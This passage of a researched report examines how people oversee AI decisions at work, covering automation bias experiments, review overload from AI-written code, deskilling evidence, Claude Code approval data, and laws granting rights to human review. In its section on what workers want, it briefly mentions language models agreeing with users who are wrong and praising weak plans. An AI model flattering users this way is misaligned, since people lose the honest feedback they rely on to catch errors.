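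The experiments in the meta-analysis date from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI systems have improved greatly since then, so more reviewers of routine decisions are now likely to be in the recruiter's second position. However, many experiments give the person the same information as the AI, which Gaudeul and colleagues did deliberately to make the comparison fair. Giving both the same information removes the main advantage a reviewer can have at work, which is knowing something the software does not.

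Wilson and colleagues' main complaint is more convincing. They object to "humanwashing", by which they mean describing a system as having a human in the loop to make it seem safe, without saying what the human does or whether it has any effect. They advise asking for evidence of that effect.

### Experts who review their own kind of work

Most people in these experiments had no stake in the decisions, and many had no experience of the work. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) argue in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* that this explains why researchers disagree about automation bias. Nine of the studies they reviewed found it and four did not.

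Five of the studies that found automation bias recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk for unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two tested people with relevant training on work they would not normally do, such as medical students labelling articles by topic. Three tested experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of bias. All four studies that found no automation bias also tested experts on realistic tasks.

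Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that people on Mechanical Turk follow the AI because they earn more by finishing quickly and gain nothing from careful checking. If so, laboratory results exaggerate how readily a committed professional would defer to the AI. A social worker who has met a family has more reason to question its risk score than a stranger paid by the task.

The review is only suggestive, though. Its explanation rests on about a dozen studies, which differed in many other ways, and its breakdown of the nine studies that found bias adds up to ten. Weaker evidence of bias also doesn't show that the bias itself is weaker, because doctors are hard to recruit for experiments and a small study can easily miss a real effect.

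At least one experiment found strong automation bias among experts on a familiar task. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82 to about 45 per cent.

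Experts may also lack the time to review decisions carefully. A content moderator with a few seconds for each post, or a manager who must review 60 dismissals in a morning, has much the same reason to hurry as a Mechanical Turk worker. Laboratory results may apply quite well to such jobs, even if they are a poor guide to how a physician treats a difficult patient. Employers should therefore ask whether their reviewers' working conditions are closer to the moderator's or the physician's.

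### What helps reviewers and what does not

Reviewers need time, but more time does not automatically produce better review. Participants in the emissions experiment spent about 55 seconds on a table, whether or not they got it right. Before adjusting for other differences, the time people took was almost uncorrelated with their accuracy. After adjusting for them, Beck and colleagues found that slower participants caught more errors but also rejected more correct suggestions. Participants chose their own speed, so the result does not show what would happen if an employer doubled the time for each case. Earlier research cited by Beck and colleagues found that people rely more on an AI system's suggestion when time is short.

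Extra time helps reviewers most when they have independent evidence to check, such as the scanner's repair record. Explanations may have disappointed in the studies Green cites partly because reviewers lacked such evidence. An explanation of a score describes how the software used its data, so it cannot reveal a fact missing from that data. It may still help a reviewer see that a score depends entirely on scanner readings, and so know what to check.

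Rules, like badly designed screens, can make it harder to disagree with an AI system than to agree with it. Allegheny County, for example, required a written justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides. Such rules can stop careless or prejudiced overrides, and Green lists them among the measures that researchers should test. The emissions experiment suggests that they will also reduce justified overrides. To get reasons without favoring agreement, an employer could ask reviewers for a sentence of explanation whether they agree or disagree.

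Reviewers need the authority to overrule the system, but that authority is not enough. Green notes that officials in most high-stakes government settings already have it, and that it has not improved outcomes on average.

The remedy with the best experimental support is to have people form their own view before they see the AI's recommendation. Green cites studies in which this improved joint decisions, although he generally doubts that design can make oversight effective. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people depend more on the AI when they see its answer first, and that letting them form a hypothesis first leads to more accurate decisions. Forming a hypothesis first is also closer to how experts normally work.

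Judging cases independently of the software takes reviewers longer than checking its recommendations. If judging a case from scratch takes ten minutes and approving a recommendation takes one, a manager with two hours can judge 12 cases or approve 120. An employer might therefore reserve independent judgement for serious decisions, such as dismissals, and a random sample of the rest. The sample would also show how often the manager and the software disagree when neither has influenced the other.

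One way designers have tried to reduce automation bias is selective prediction, in which a system gives no advice when it is likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports a test with clinicians. The method limited the overall harm, but clinicians missed more problems that patients really had (false negatives). Perhaps some of them took the lack of advice as a sign that nothing was wrong. A missed illness can be worse than an unnecessary test, so a method that improves overall results may still be a bad choice for a hospital.

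Reviewers also need a reason to stay attentive. Faas and colleagues warn that overseeing AI can turn experts into monitors of work they used to do, leaving them with a job that is monotonous, stressful or far from what they trained for. They use a model from work psychology to assess whether a job is stimulating, lets people master something, gives them agency, connects them with others and makes tolerable demands. Employers could apply this by letting reviewers handle some cases from start to finish, although this has not yet been tested as a way to catch more errors. Motivation may also have limits, since the bonus in the emissions experiment did not help people with errors they were unable to recognise.

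### When there is too much to review

AI can produce work faster than an employer can add reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company where this happened. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double engineers' output within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before someone merges it into the main code.

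He and colleagues analysed 196,212 pull requests that 802 developers at one company opened between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end of that period, the average active developer opened 44.3 a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025, and the company had labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as written by AI. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

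The company coped mainly by automating review. The share of pull requests checked by an AI reviewer rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share reviewed by a human fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The table applies these approximate shares to the growth in volume, starting from 100 pull requests.

| | Before | April 2026 |
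|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that nobody reviewed grew ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the period, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading that found nothing wrong, but if developers had doubled the amount of code they read closely, they would probably have commented more.

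Despite this, the usual signs of quality hardly changed. Developers merged 85 per cent of pull requests, down from 91 per cent, and the share that undid an earlier change fell slightly. After a developer merged code written by AI, her next pull request within two weeks was no more likely to be a bug fix than a new feature. He and his colleagues regard this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It also gives reason to think that some of the earlier review was unnecessary.

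The figures cannot show that review still worked. The merge rate depends on the reviewers, so it stays high if they become more lenient. A change is reverted, or undone, only if somebody notices a problem. For example, developers might have time to trace and undo only ten bad changes a month. If output doubled from 1,000 to 2,000 changes and the number of bad ones doubled too, the revert rate would fall from 1 to 0.5 per cent while more bad code stayed in the product. Reverts also miss problems that emerge slowly, such as undiscovered security holes or code that becomes hard to maintain. Bug fixes per developer grew faster than pull requests as a whole, but He and colleagues could not tell whether the fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code.

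This company was keen on AI and did not limit developers' spending on it, so its reviewers may have been under unusually high pressure. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports partly similar data from 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. People typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-assisted pull requests than of others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, the number of comments human reviewers wrote per line of code had fallen to 36 per cent of its early 2024 level for AI-assisted work and 46 per cent for other work. Reviewers therefore did not make up for lighter reading of AI-assisted work by reading other work more closely, though some of that other work may have involved AI use that left no trace.

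Researchers disagree about whether AI-written code slows reviewers down. When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month, AI-written changes took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to merging. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that people merged the work of all five agents it studied faster, on average, than human work, although the work of four of the five received more comments. Developers may give agents simpler tasks, which would shorten the agents' unadjusted average times.

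He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside targets for output, and decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human review. Employers who use AI to make decisions about people could do the same, for example by limiting the dismissals that software may recommend each week to the number a manager can investigate. They have more reason to, because their mistakes are harder to see than faulty code, which may eventually crash. A warehouse picker who loses her job because of a broken scanner may just look for another job, and the warehouse's records will show a decision that a manager approved and nobody reversed.

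## Whether workers who use AI keep their judgement and skills

Many workers choose to use an AI assistant or agent, but they may cede control to it out of habit as they hand over more of their work and get less practice. There is fairly good evidence that people learn less when AI does a task for them. It is much less clear that experienced workers lose skills they already have. Most chatbot users seem to direct the chatbot themselves, but people who use agents often approve work they would once have done themselves.

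### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about people who supervise automated industrial plants and aircraft. Engineers automated whatever they could, partly because they considered operators unreliable, and left the operators to watch the machines and take over when something went wrong. Bainbridge pointed out that people keep a skill by using it. Automation removes operators' everyday practice, but they must still step in when conditions are abnormal, which takes more skill than routine operation.

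She expected the problem to grow, because the first people to supervise an automated plant had learned to run it by hand but their successors would not have. The most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators would rarely have to take over. She suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short part of each shift, or having them practise on a simulator.

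The same could happen in an office. A tax adviser who prepares 400 returns a year would prepare only eight if her firm's AI system took over all but the hardest 2 per cent, and all eight would be harder than the ones she learned on.

Unlike Bainbridge's operators, the tax preparer can still do some easy returns by hand if she chose the system herself. But she may find failures harder to notice than they do. Pilots know they have to fly when an autopilot disconnects, whereas a wrong tax return may look just like a correct one. She therefore needs her skills to recognise a failure as well as to deal with it.

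### What people do with a chatbot's answers

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines who directs the work in 249,834 conversations with Claude.ai, a chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic. The conversations are a random sample from two weeks in April and May 2026. An AI model labelled each one by the stakes of the task, what the user did with the output and the user's level on the Human Agency Scale.

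The model rated 72 per cent of conversations as led by the human with help from AI, and 18.2 per cent as led by the AI. The 72 per cent is 176,319 of the 244,959 conversations that received a rating, and would be 70.6 per cent of the whole sample. The choice of denominator matters more for another headline result, that the AI taught the user something in 67 per cent of conversations. That figure covers only the 175,000 conversations in which the user was trying to learn, and falls to 47 per cent of the whole sample.

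A bigger difficulty is that the scale measures users' involvement and not their authority. The model was instructed to choose the label "human-led" when the AI "requires human input to successfully complete the task". A chatbot can do little until somebody gives it the details, so a user who pastes in a contract, answers two questions and accepts all the advice might count as leading.

How users handled the answers is better evidence of judgement. They used the output unchanged in 21 per cent of the lowest-stakes conversations and 13 per cent of the highest-stakes ones. They substantially reworked it in 46 per cent of the lowest-stakes conversations and 60 per cent of those one level below the top. At the highest level, reworking fell to 52 per cent, while the share of users who mainly asked for explanations rose from 11 to 21 per cent.

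Shao and colleagues interpret this last change in two ways. In one passage they take it to mean that people scrutinise the output most closely before relying on it, and in another they warn that oversight may be weakening where it matters most. Each interpretation could be true of different users, since someone who asks about a clause in a legal filing may be checking it or may know too little to change it.

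The fall in unmodified use may also be partly due to conversation length, which averaged 6.5 turns at the lowest stakes and 12.4 at the highest. Longer conversations give people more chances to revise the output within the chat. The data do not include edits that users made after closing the chat.

The AI led 58.7 per cent of conversations about making slide presentations but only 4.9 per cent of those about personal medical questions. Yet almost every kind of task included both human-led and AI-led conversations, which suggests that people choose how much to hand over to the AI.

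These results depend on the accuracy of the labels, which the researchers had little opportunity to check. For each type of label, they took ten conversations from a public collection and compared the model's answers with their own. The answers matched 56 per cent of the time at first, so the researchers rewrote the instructions until the model got all ten right. A model that mislabels a quarter of conversations would still get ten out of ten new examples right about 6 per cent of the time. The chance is higher here because the researchers tested the model on the same examples they had used to improve the instructions.

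The researchers work at Stanford University and drew their own conclusions, but Anthropic supplied the data, ran the analysis and, to protect privacy, gave them only grouped results. The sample comes from the consumer chatbot, so it includes coursework and health questions as well as paid work. It leaves out Anthropic's agent products, where users hand over much longer tasks. It also covers only two weeks, so it cannot show whether the same people check less as they get used to the chatbot.

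### Doctors who worked without AI again

Researchers have to test people without AI to find out whether they lose a skill. The best-known tests come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for growths that could become cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious growths on the screen during the examination.

In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of experienced doctors in Poland who had begun to use AI in some of their colonoscopies. The researchers compared the colonoscopies done without AI before and after it was introduced. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

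Sánchez's review of AI in medical diagnosis, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), treats this kind of before-and-after result as a signal that needs further testing. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. Doctors with more patients to examine, for example, might find fewer growths whatever software they used.

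A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies at three clinics. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The table shows the share of examinations in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

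| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced doctors clearly found more with AI. The detection rate after AI did not differ significantly from the rate before it in either group. Six of the 13 doctors found less in the last phase than in the first, and five found more.

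The trial cannot rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the 95 per cent confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, almost as large as the one in Poland. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The less experienced group had also gained about 17 months of experience since the first phase, so an unchanged rate might mean that they learned less than they would have without AI, although time by itself had no clear effect in the trial.

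Another difference is that the doctors in Poland were still using AI for other patients when they were tested, while those in Norway had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors may become less attentive while they use AI and recover after they give it up. If so, the Polish result is the better guide to how doctors would cope with a morning's outage, and the Norwegian result to whether a hospital could stop using AI altogether. Neither study tested the same doctors both while they were using AI and after they had stopped, which would be the best way to find out whether they recover.

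Two further studies are more encouraging. Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years after AI arrived and found that they did no worse without it. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on that study, calls the result reassuring, though three years of extra experience could have hidden a loss. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies than doctors trained in the usual way. The study included only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could account for the difference.

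### Learning to code with AI

Using AI may harm beginners more than experts, because beginners have not already learned to do the work without it. In a randomised trial by Shen and Tamkin (2026), 52 software developers did a learning task with or without AI and then took a test without it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that those who had used AI scored 17 per cent lower and did not finish the task significantly faster. The difference in scores was 0.74 standard deviations, which would place the average AI user below about 77 per cent of the other group. Developers who had delegated the work to the AI scored lowest.

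*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 students who had AI help with 26 who did not. The students with AI scored higher on the coding tasks (0.89 out of 1, against 0.69) but lower on two later quizzes about what they had done. Immediately after the session, 48 per cent of them could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 85 per cent of the others. They also spent about half as long on one task (5.9 minutes against 11.4), so part of the difference may come from spending less time with the code.

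Higher scores with AI benefit an employer, but they can also hide how little someone has learned. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people's results with AI on logic puzzles overstated how well they did afterwards without it. Working alone, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. However, the researchers randomised only the cost of help, and participants chose whether to ask for it, so people who were learning more slowly may have asked more often.

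Other experiments suggest that the design of the tool matters. *AI Cosmos* (2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned 54 learners to an ordinary chatbot, an AI teacher that was not allowed to give complete solutions, or the same teacher plus a workbench for writing, running and correcting code. The group with the workbench learned most, regardless of prior knowledge. This suggests that people gain from doing the work themselves, not just from being refused the answer. But the system's developers ran the trial, each group had fewer than 20 people, and no group learned without AI for comparison.

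Results can also differ between institutions. *AI-Generated Traces for Novice Programmers* (2026) describes a study in which beginners at two universities received AI-generated traces, which show step by step what a program does as it runs. Students at TU Delft in the Netherlands did better immediately afterwards, mainly on one topic, but the traces had no significant effect at the University of Toronto.

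The evidence is strongest against letting AI produce the solution while someone is supposed to be learning. But the trials are small and short, and none followed people into a job. A developer who remembers little about one library may have learned something else useful, such as how to describe a problem to an AI system.

### Motivation after the help stops

After using AI, people may also lose interest in working alone. *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (Suqing Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports four online experiments with more than 3,500 participants. Some participants used a chatbot for one task, such as writing a short text, and then did a different task alone. The chatbot improved their work on the first task but not on the second. They also found the second task less interesting and more boring than the first, while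 people who had worked alone throughout reported little change.

This boredom could help explain how people form a habit of using AI, since it gives them another reason to ask the AI next time. But the experiments measured feelings within a single session. Unaided work may have seemed dull only because it came straight after something easier, and the boredom might wear off within a day. To find out whether it lasts, researchers would have to follow employees for weeks after they stopped using AI.

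### What workers and developers want from AI

Whether people keep using their own judgement depends partly on how the software behaves. Ranjit and colleagues also asked the workers in their survey how an AI system that helped with their tasks should behave, and asked 197 developers how they would design one. Both groups rated 12 traits on five-point scales.

Workers and developers disagreed most about whether AI should be straightforward, as workers wanted, or polite, as developers preferred. This difference was significant in 16 of 19 sectors, where it averaged 1.6 points. Workers also wanted more tolerant, practical and flexible systems, while developers wanted stricter, more imaginative and more determined ones. Both groups wanted AI that adapts to the user and is open to challenge.

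Disagreement about strictness was greatest in social services and education, where workers often have to make exceptions. A strict system might reject a late essay that a teacher has good reason to accept, which would leave her less room for judgement even though she chose the software. Politeness can also be a problem. Ranjit and colleagues link it to language models' tendency to agree with users who are wrong. A social worker whose assistant praises a weak plan has less reason to reconsider it.

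The sector figures are less reliable than they seem because they too come from ratings that a language model simulated. However, the human ratings showed the same main disagreement. The developers were mostly software, data and IT engineers recruited online, so they may not have built the tools that these workers use.

Ranjit and colleagues propose that an AI tool ask workers for two or three ideas of their own before it drafts anything, and let them mark the parts they want to do themselves. They did not test this, but it resembles the best-supported remedy for reviewers, which is to form a view before seeing the AI's recommendation.

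### From doing to approving

An AI agent changes the user's part in the work more than a chatbot does. A programmer who asks a chatbot for code puts it into her program, runs it and sees what happens. An agent does these steps itself. She describes the goal, approves a plan or individual actions, and looks at the result. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, so the agent may replace much of the practice they used to get from writing code.

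Claude Code used to ask for permission by default before actions such as running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 per cent of these requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with approvals switched off. However, users rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent presented.

Most of the commands were probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that people had stopped thinking. A programmer is well placed to judge a plan, which sets out what the agent is trying to achieve, but one command among hundreds gives her little information and interrupts her work. If she ignores the commands but argues about the plan, she may still be making the decisions she cares about.

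People also seem to give agents more freedom as they gain experience. In an earlier study by Anthropic, new users let the agent act without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, according to The Decoder. For people who had used it about 750 times, the figure was more than 40 per cent, according to Blockchain News. Digital Watch reports in *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have moved from approving each action to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed.

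The experienced users may have been more willing to let the agent act from the start, rather than coming to trust it through use, because people who distrust an agent are unlikely to use it 750 times. Following the same users over time would show whether their trust grew. The figures also come mainly from software development, where people can run tests to see whether the code works. A social worker who let an agent contact families without her approval would have no comparable test.

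In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing requests for permission with automated checks in new sessions on several of its plans. A separate program now blocks actions that it classifies as risky and allows the rest. In October, the company announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps on these plans. Users can switch back, but people often leave default settings alone, and those who do let Anthropic decide which actions need a person's approval. Anthropic published its figures on approvals to explain this change, so it had an interest in showing that people were poor at checking commands.

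### Willing delegation and dependence

People can exercise agency by handing over a task. Managers delegate routinely, and people don't think they have lost control because someone else types their letters. The social worker who lets AI write her notes is in a similar position if she chose to do so, can tell a good note from a bad one, and can take the task back. She becomes dependent when taking it back becomes unreasonably difficult.

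Workers can come to depend on AI because they lose skill or because their employer reorganises the job around the software. Suppose the social worker's employer has used the time AI saves to raise her caseload from 10 families to 13. Each family takes four hours of her week if she writes the notes herself, so 13 families would take 13 × 4 = 52 hours. Even if she still writes as well as ever, she could not stop using AI without working 12 extra hours a week or persuading her employer to reduce her caseload.

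Some dependence on tools is harmless. Most accountants would struggle without a calculator, but calculators rarely fail and accountants can still recognise an absurd total. Dependence is more serious when the tool makes mistakes that only a skilled person would notice, or when its supplier can raise the price or change how it works.

The present data cannot separate willing delegation from dependence, because both produce the same records of frequent use and few corrections. An employer or researcher could tell them apart with evidence of several kinds:

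- **Unaided tests.** Workers would do some tasks without AI before it arrives, while they are using it, and again some months after giving it up. If their results fell and then recovered, the loss was temporary.
- **Changes in the tool's reliability.** If the software gets worse at a task, people who delegate willingly should take more of it back. Those who hand over just as much as before may be acting from habit, or may have stopped noticing mistakes.
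- **The cost of refusing.** Researchers could offer randomly chosen workers a month without AI, with a workload to match. If many accepted, and few had worked without it at the normal workload, the job was keeping them dependent.

The last test needs the employer's cooperation, since a worker cannot reduce her own caseload. Any of these tests would need repeating as tools improve, because a skill worth practising now may not be worth practising in five years.

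Measures of skill loss work best for people who learned the job before AI arrived. A new social worker who has never written a note without AI has no earlier performance to compare with, so researchers would have to compare her with colleagues who trained without it. Those colleagues will eventually retire, like the manually trained operators in the automated plants Bainbridge described, and researchers will then lose that comparison.

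## What legal rights to human review require of employers

Several laws now entitle workers to have a person make decisions about them or review decisions made by software. The laws differ most in how much automation triggers them. Some apply only if no person had a real part in the decision, while others apply whenever software supported it. None sets a minimum review time per case or a maximum number of cases per reviewer.

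### Seven rules compared

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that software makes alone. The UK kept this rule when it left the EU, then rewrote it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the EU's AI Act, suppliers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them (Article 14), and employers must appoint those people (Article 26). The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 covers companies that organise work through apps or websites. In June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, adopted Convention No. 193, which also covers platform work.

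California has both state privacy regulations on automated decisions and Senate Bill 947 (SB 947), the "No Robo Bosses Act". Governor Newsom signed the act on 30 September 2026, almost a year after he vetoed its predecessor.

| Rule | Decisions covered | Automation that triggers it | When a person must act | What the reviewer must be able to do | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (applies now) | Those with legal or similarly significant effects | Software decides alone | Before the decision; afterwards if an exception applies | Change the decision, according to regulators' guidance | Chance to contest; compensation; fines up to €20 million or 4% of turnover |
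| UK rules of 2025 (apply now) | As in the GDPR | No meaningful human involvement | Afterwards, on request | Not defined in detail | Chance to contest; compensation; fines |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (from 2 December 2027) | Hiring, promotion, dismissal, task allocation and monitoring with high-risk AI | AI supports the decision | While the system is in use | Understand, disregard, override or stop the system | Explanation; complaint to a regulator; fines |
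| Platform Work Directive, Articles 10 and 11 (through national law) | Decisions about platform workers | Software takes or supports the decision | Before a suspension or termination; afterwards on request | Override the system, without being punished for it | Reply within two weeks; correction or compensation; fines |
| ILO Convention No. 193, Article 15 (after ratification) | Non-payment, suspension and termination on platforms | Software generates the decision | Afterwards, on request | Not defined | Review; other remedies under national law |
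| California privacy rules (from 1 January 2027 for systems already in use) | Hiring, pay, work allocation, discipline and dismissal | Software replaces or substantially replaces human decisions | Before the decision, or on appeal | Interpret the output, weigh other information and change the decision | Opt-out or appeal; fines |
| SB 947 (from 1 July 2027) | Discipline and dismissal of employees | Employer relies "solely" or "primarily" on software | Before the decision | Check the output against data or other evidence | $500 penalty; orders by the state |

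### When software alone has decided

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects, as a dismissal does. An employer may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if it is authorised by law, or if the person explicitly consents. If the employer relies on the contract or on consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

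In joint guidelines in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities required human involvement to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. If a single click were enough, employers could easily avoid the rule.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar standard on 4 April 2023. Uber had deactivated the accounts of drivers in the UK and Portugal whom it accused of fraud. The company said that specialists in its risk team had examined the cases, and a lower court had accepted this. The appeal court found that human involvement was little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown that its staff spoke to the drivers before deciding, or what qualifications the staff had, and its messages to the drivers were too general to suggest that anyone had studied the facts.

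In related rulings the same day, the court found that Uber and its competitor Ola had also automated other decisions. Ola, for example, gave drivers fraud probability scores and earnings profiles, which affected the rides its app offered them. So a worker can be subject to an automated decision long before she loses her account.

The EU Court of Justice widened the rule further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a low score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant would have had no effective protection, because the bank could not explain the score and the agency would have had no duty to explain it.

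An employer that buys scores from an outside company, for example to screen applicants, is in much the same position as the bank. The ruling is harder to apply when an employer calculates the score itself, because the worker can then hold one organisation responsible for both the score and the decision. It is also unclear how a court would decide that an employer relied strongly on a score, since rarely overriding scores does not by itself prove this.

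In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the Court of Justice held that people subject to such decisions are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data to reach the result. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the outcome might help. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides what she may see.

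The UK's 2025 Act uses the phrase "meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision depended on profiling, which includes using personal data to evaluate performance at work. Ministers can add detail by regulation. The Act also now lets UK employers use software alone to make most kinds of significant decision, as long as they tell the worker and offer human review on request. This permission doesn't extend to decisions that rely on sensitive data such as health records. In the EU, significant decisions made by software alone remain unlawful unless an exception applies.

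### What the reviewer must be able to do

California's privacy regulations have the most exact test of human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A decision that meets this test does not count as automated. Otherwise, the business must notify workers in advance and either let them opt out or offer an appeal to a qualified person who can overturn the result. For hiring and work allocation, the business can also avoid offering an opt-out by showing that the system works as intended and does not discriminate.

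The AI Act sets stricter requirements for the system's design. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. Employers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them support. These duties apply even if a manager makes the final decision, so they cover decisions that Article 22 of the GDPR does not. However, a worker cannot use them to demand a review. Article 86 of the AI Act gives her a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, and she can complain to a regulator.

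The AI Act also leaves out software that follows only rules written by people. The Act might therefore not cover a program that divides items scanned by hours worked, but it would cover a system that learned from past dismissals.

The Platform Work Directive gives individuals more rights. The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract. For these and other serious decisions, the platform must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. The worker can also discuss the decision with a contact person and request a review, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks.

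Of the seven rules, only the directive expressly protects the people who oversee the system. Platforms may not dismiss or discipline them for doing their job, including overriding automated decisions. This addresses the fear of blame that discouraged overrides in Poland's employment offices. Platforms must also have enough staff for effective oversight, which is the closest any of the rules comes to limiting a reviewer's workload.

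Its deadlines for correction and review are poorly aligned, though. A platform must correct a decision that infringes a worker's rights within two weeks of making it, but it also has two weeks to answer a request for review. A worker who asks for a review on the tenth day may not get an answer until the twenty-fourth, ten days after the correction deadline. If correction is no longer possible, the platform must offer compensation.

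Convention No. 193 is vaguer. Platforms must provide a review, "as appropriate", of decisions to withhold money, suspend an account or end the work, and must have "appropriate human involvement". De Stefano (2026) argues in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* that this requires a person who can consider the worker's explanation, examine the facts and reverse the decision. He says a second automated check that uses the same data and logic would not be a real review. This reading is reasonable, since having the software repeat its calculation would be of little use to workers. But De Stefano assisted the workers' side during the negotiations, and he notes that employers and workers settled Article 15 in private, which leaves courts little record of what they intended.

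The text of SB 947, printed in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), bans employers from relying "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If they rely on it "primarily", a person must corroborate the decision, and the employer may not use output that this person finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employee must receive a written notice and can ask for a description of her data.

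The law does not define "primarily", so employers and employees are likely to disagree about decisions in which a score was one reason among several. It also allows the reviewer to corroborate the decision with the same data that produced the score, although she may use personnel files, witness interviews or other evidence instead. De Stefano would not count a software check of the same data as a review, and a person who consults only that data can miss the same errors.

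Earlier versions of the bill were stronger. Legislators first wanted to require notice whenever a system "assists" with a decision, a word that business groups had opposed in the bill's predecessor. They later dropped that wording, removed workers' right to 12 months of their data, and replaced "worker" with "employee", which excluded gig workers.

### A warehouse dismissal under each law

Suppose the warehouse dismisses the picker whose score was low because of a faulty scanner. The manager opened the software's recommendation and confirmed it 15 seconds later, without looking at the repair record.

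If the warehouse is in the EU, the picker has a good argument that software alone made the decision. The manager could not have considered all the relevant data in 15 seconds, and the Amsterdam court gave no weight to staff whose involvement was symbolic. The warehouse must be able to show that it complied with the GDPR, so it would need evidence of what the manager did, and its own records of the 15 seconds would count against it.

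The warehouse operator might argue that the automated decision was necessary for the employment contract. This would be hard to defend, because a manager could have investigated the case. Consent is also a weak defence, since an employee may agree only because she fears losing her job.

The picker could ask how the system had used her data. Suppose her score was 72 and the threshold was 80, but she would have scored 88 without the shifts on which her scanner failed. Telling her this would be a useful explanation under the reasoning in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, and would give her strong evidence for an appeal. Whether she gets her job back would depend mainly on her country's employment law.

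Article 22 would not help her if the manager had spent half an hour on the file, read the repair record and dismissed her anyway, because a person would then have made the decision. The dismissal would be just as unfair, but she would have to argue in a labour court that it was unjustified, whatever part software had played.

In the UK, 15 seconds would probably not count as meaningful involvement either. However, data protection law would allow the dismissal if the warehouse told the picker about it, let her respond and gave her a human review when she asked. She would already have lost her job by then, so the review's value would depend on whether the reviewer could reinstate her. She could also claim unfair dismissal if she had worked there long enough to qualify.

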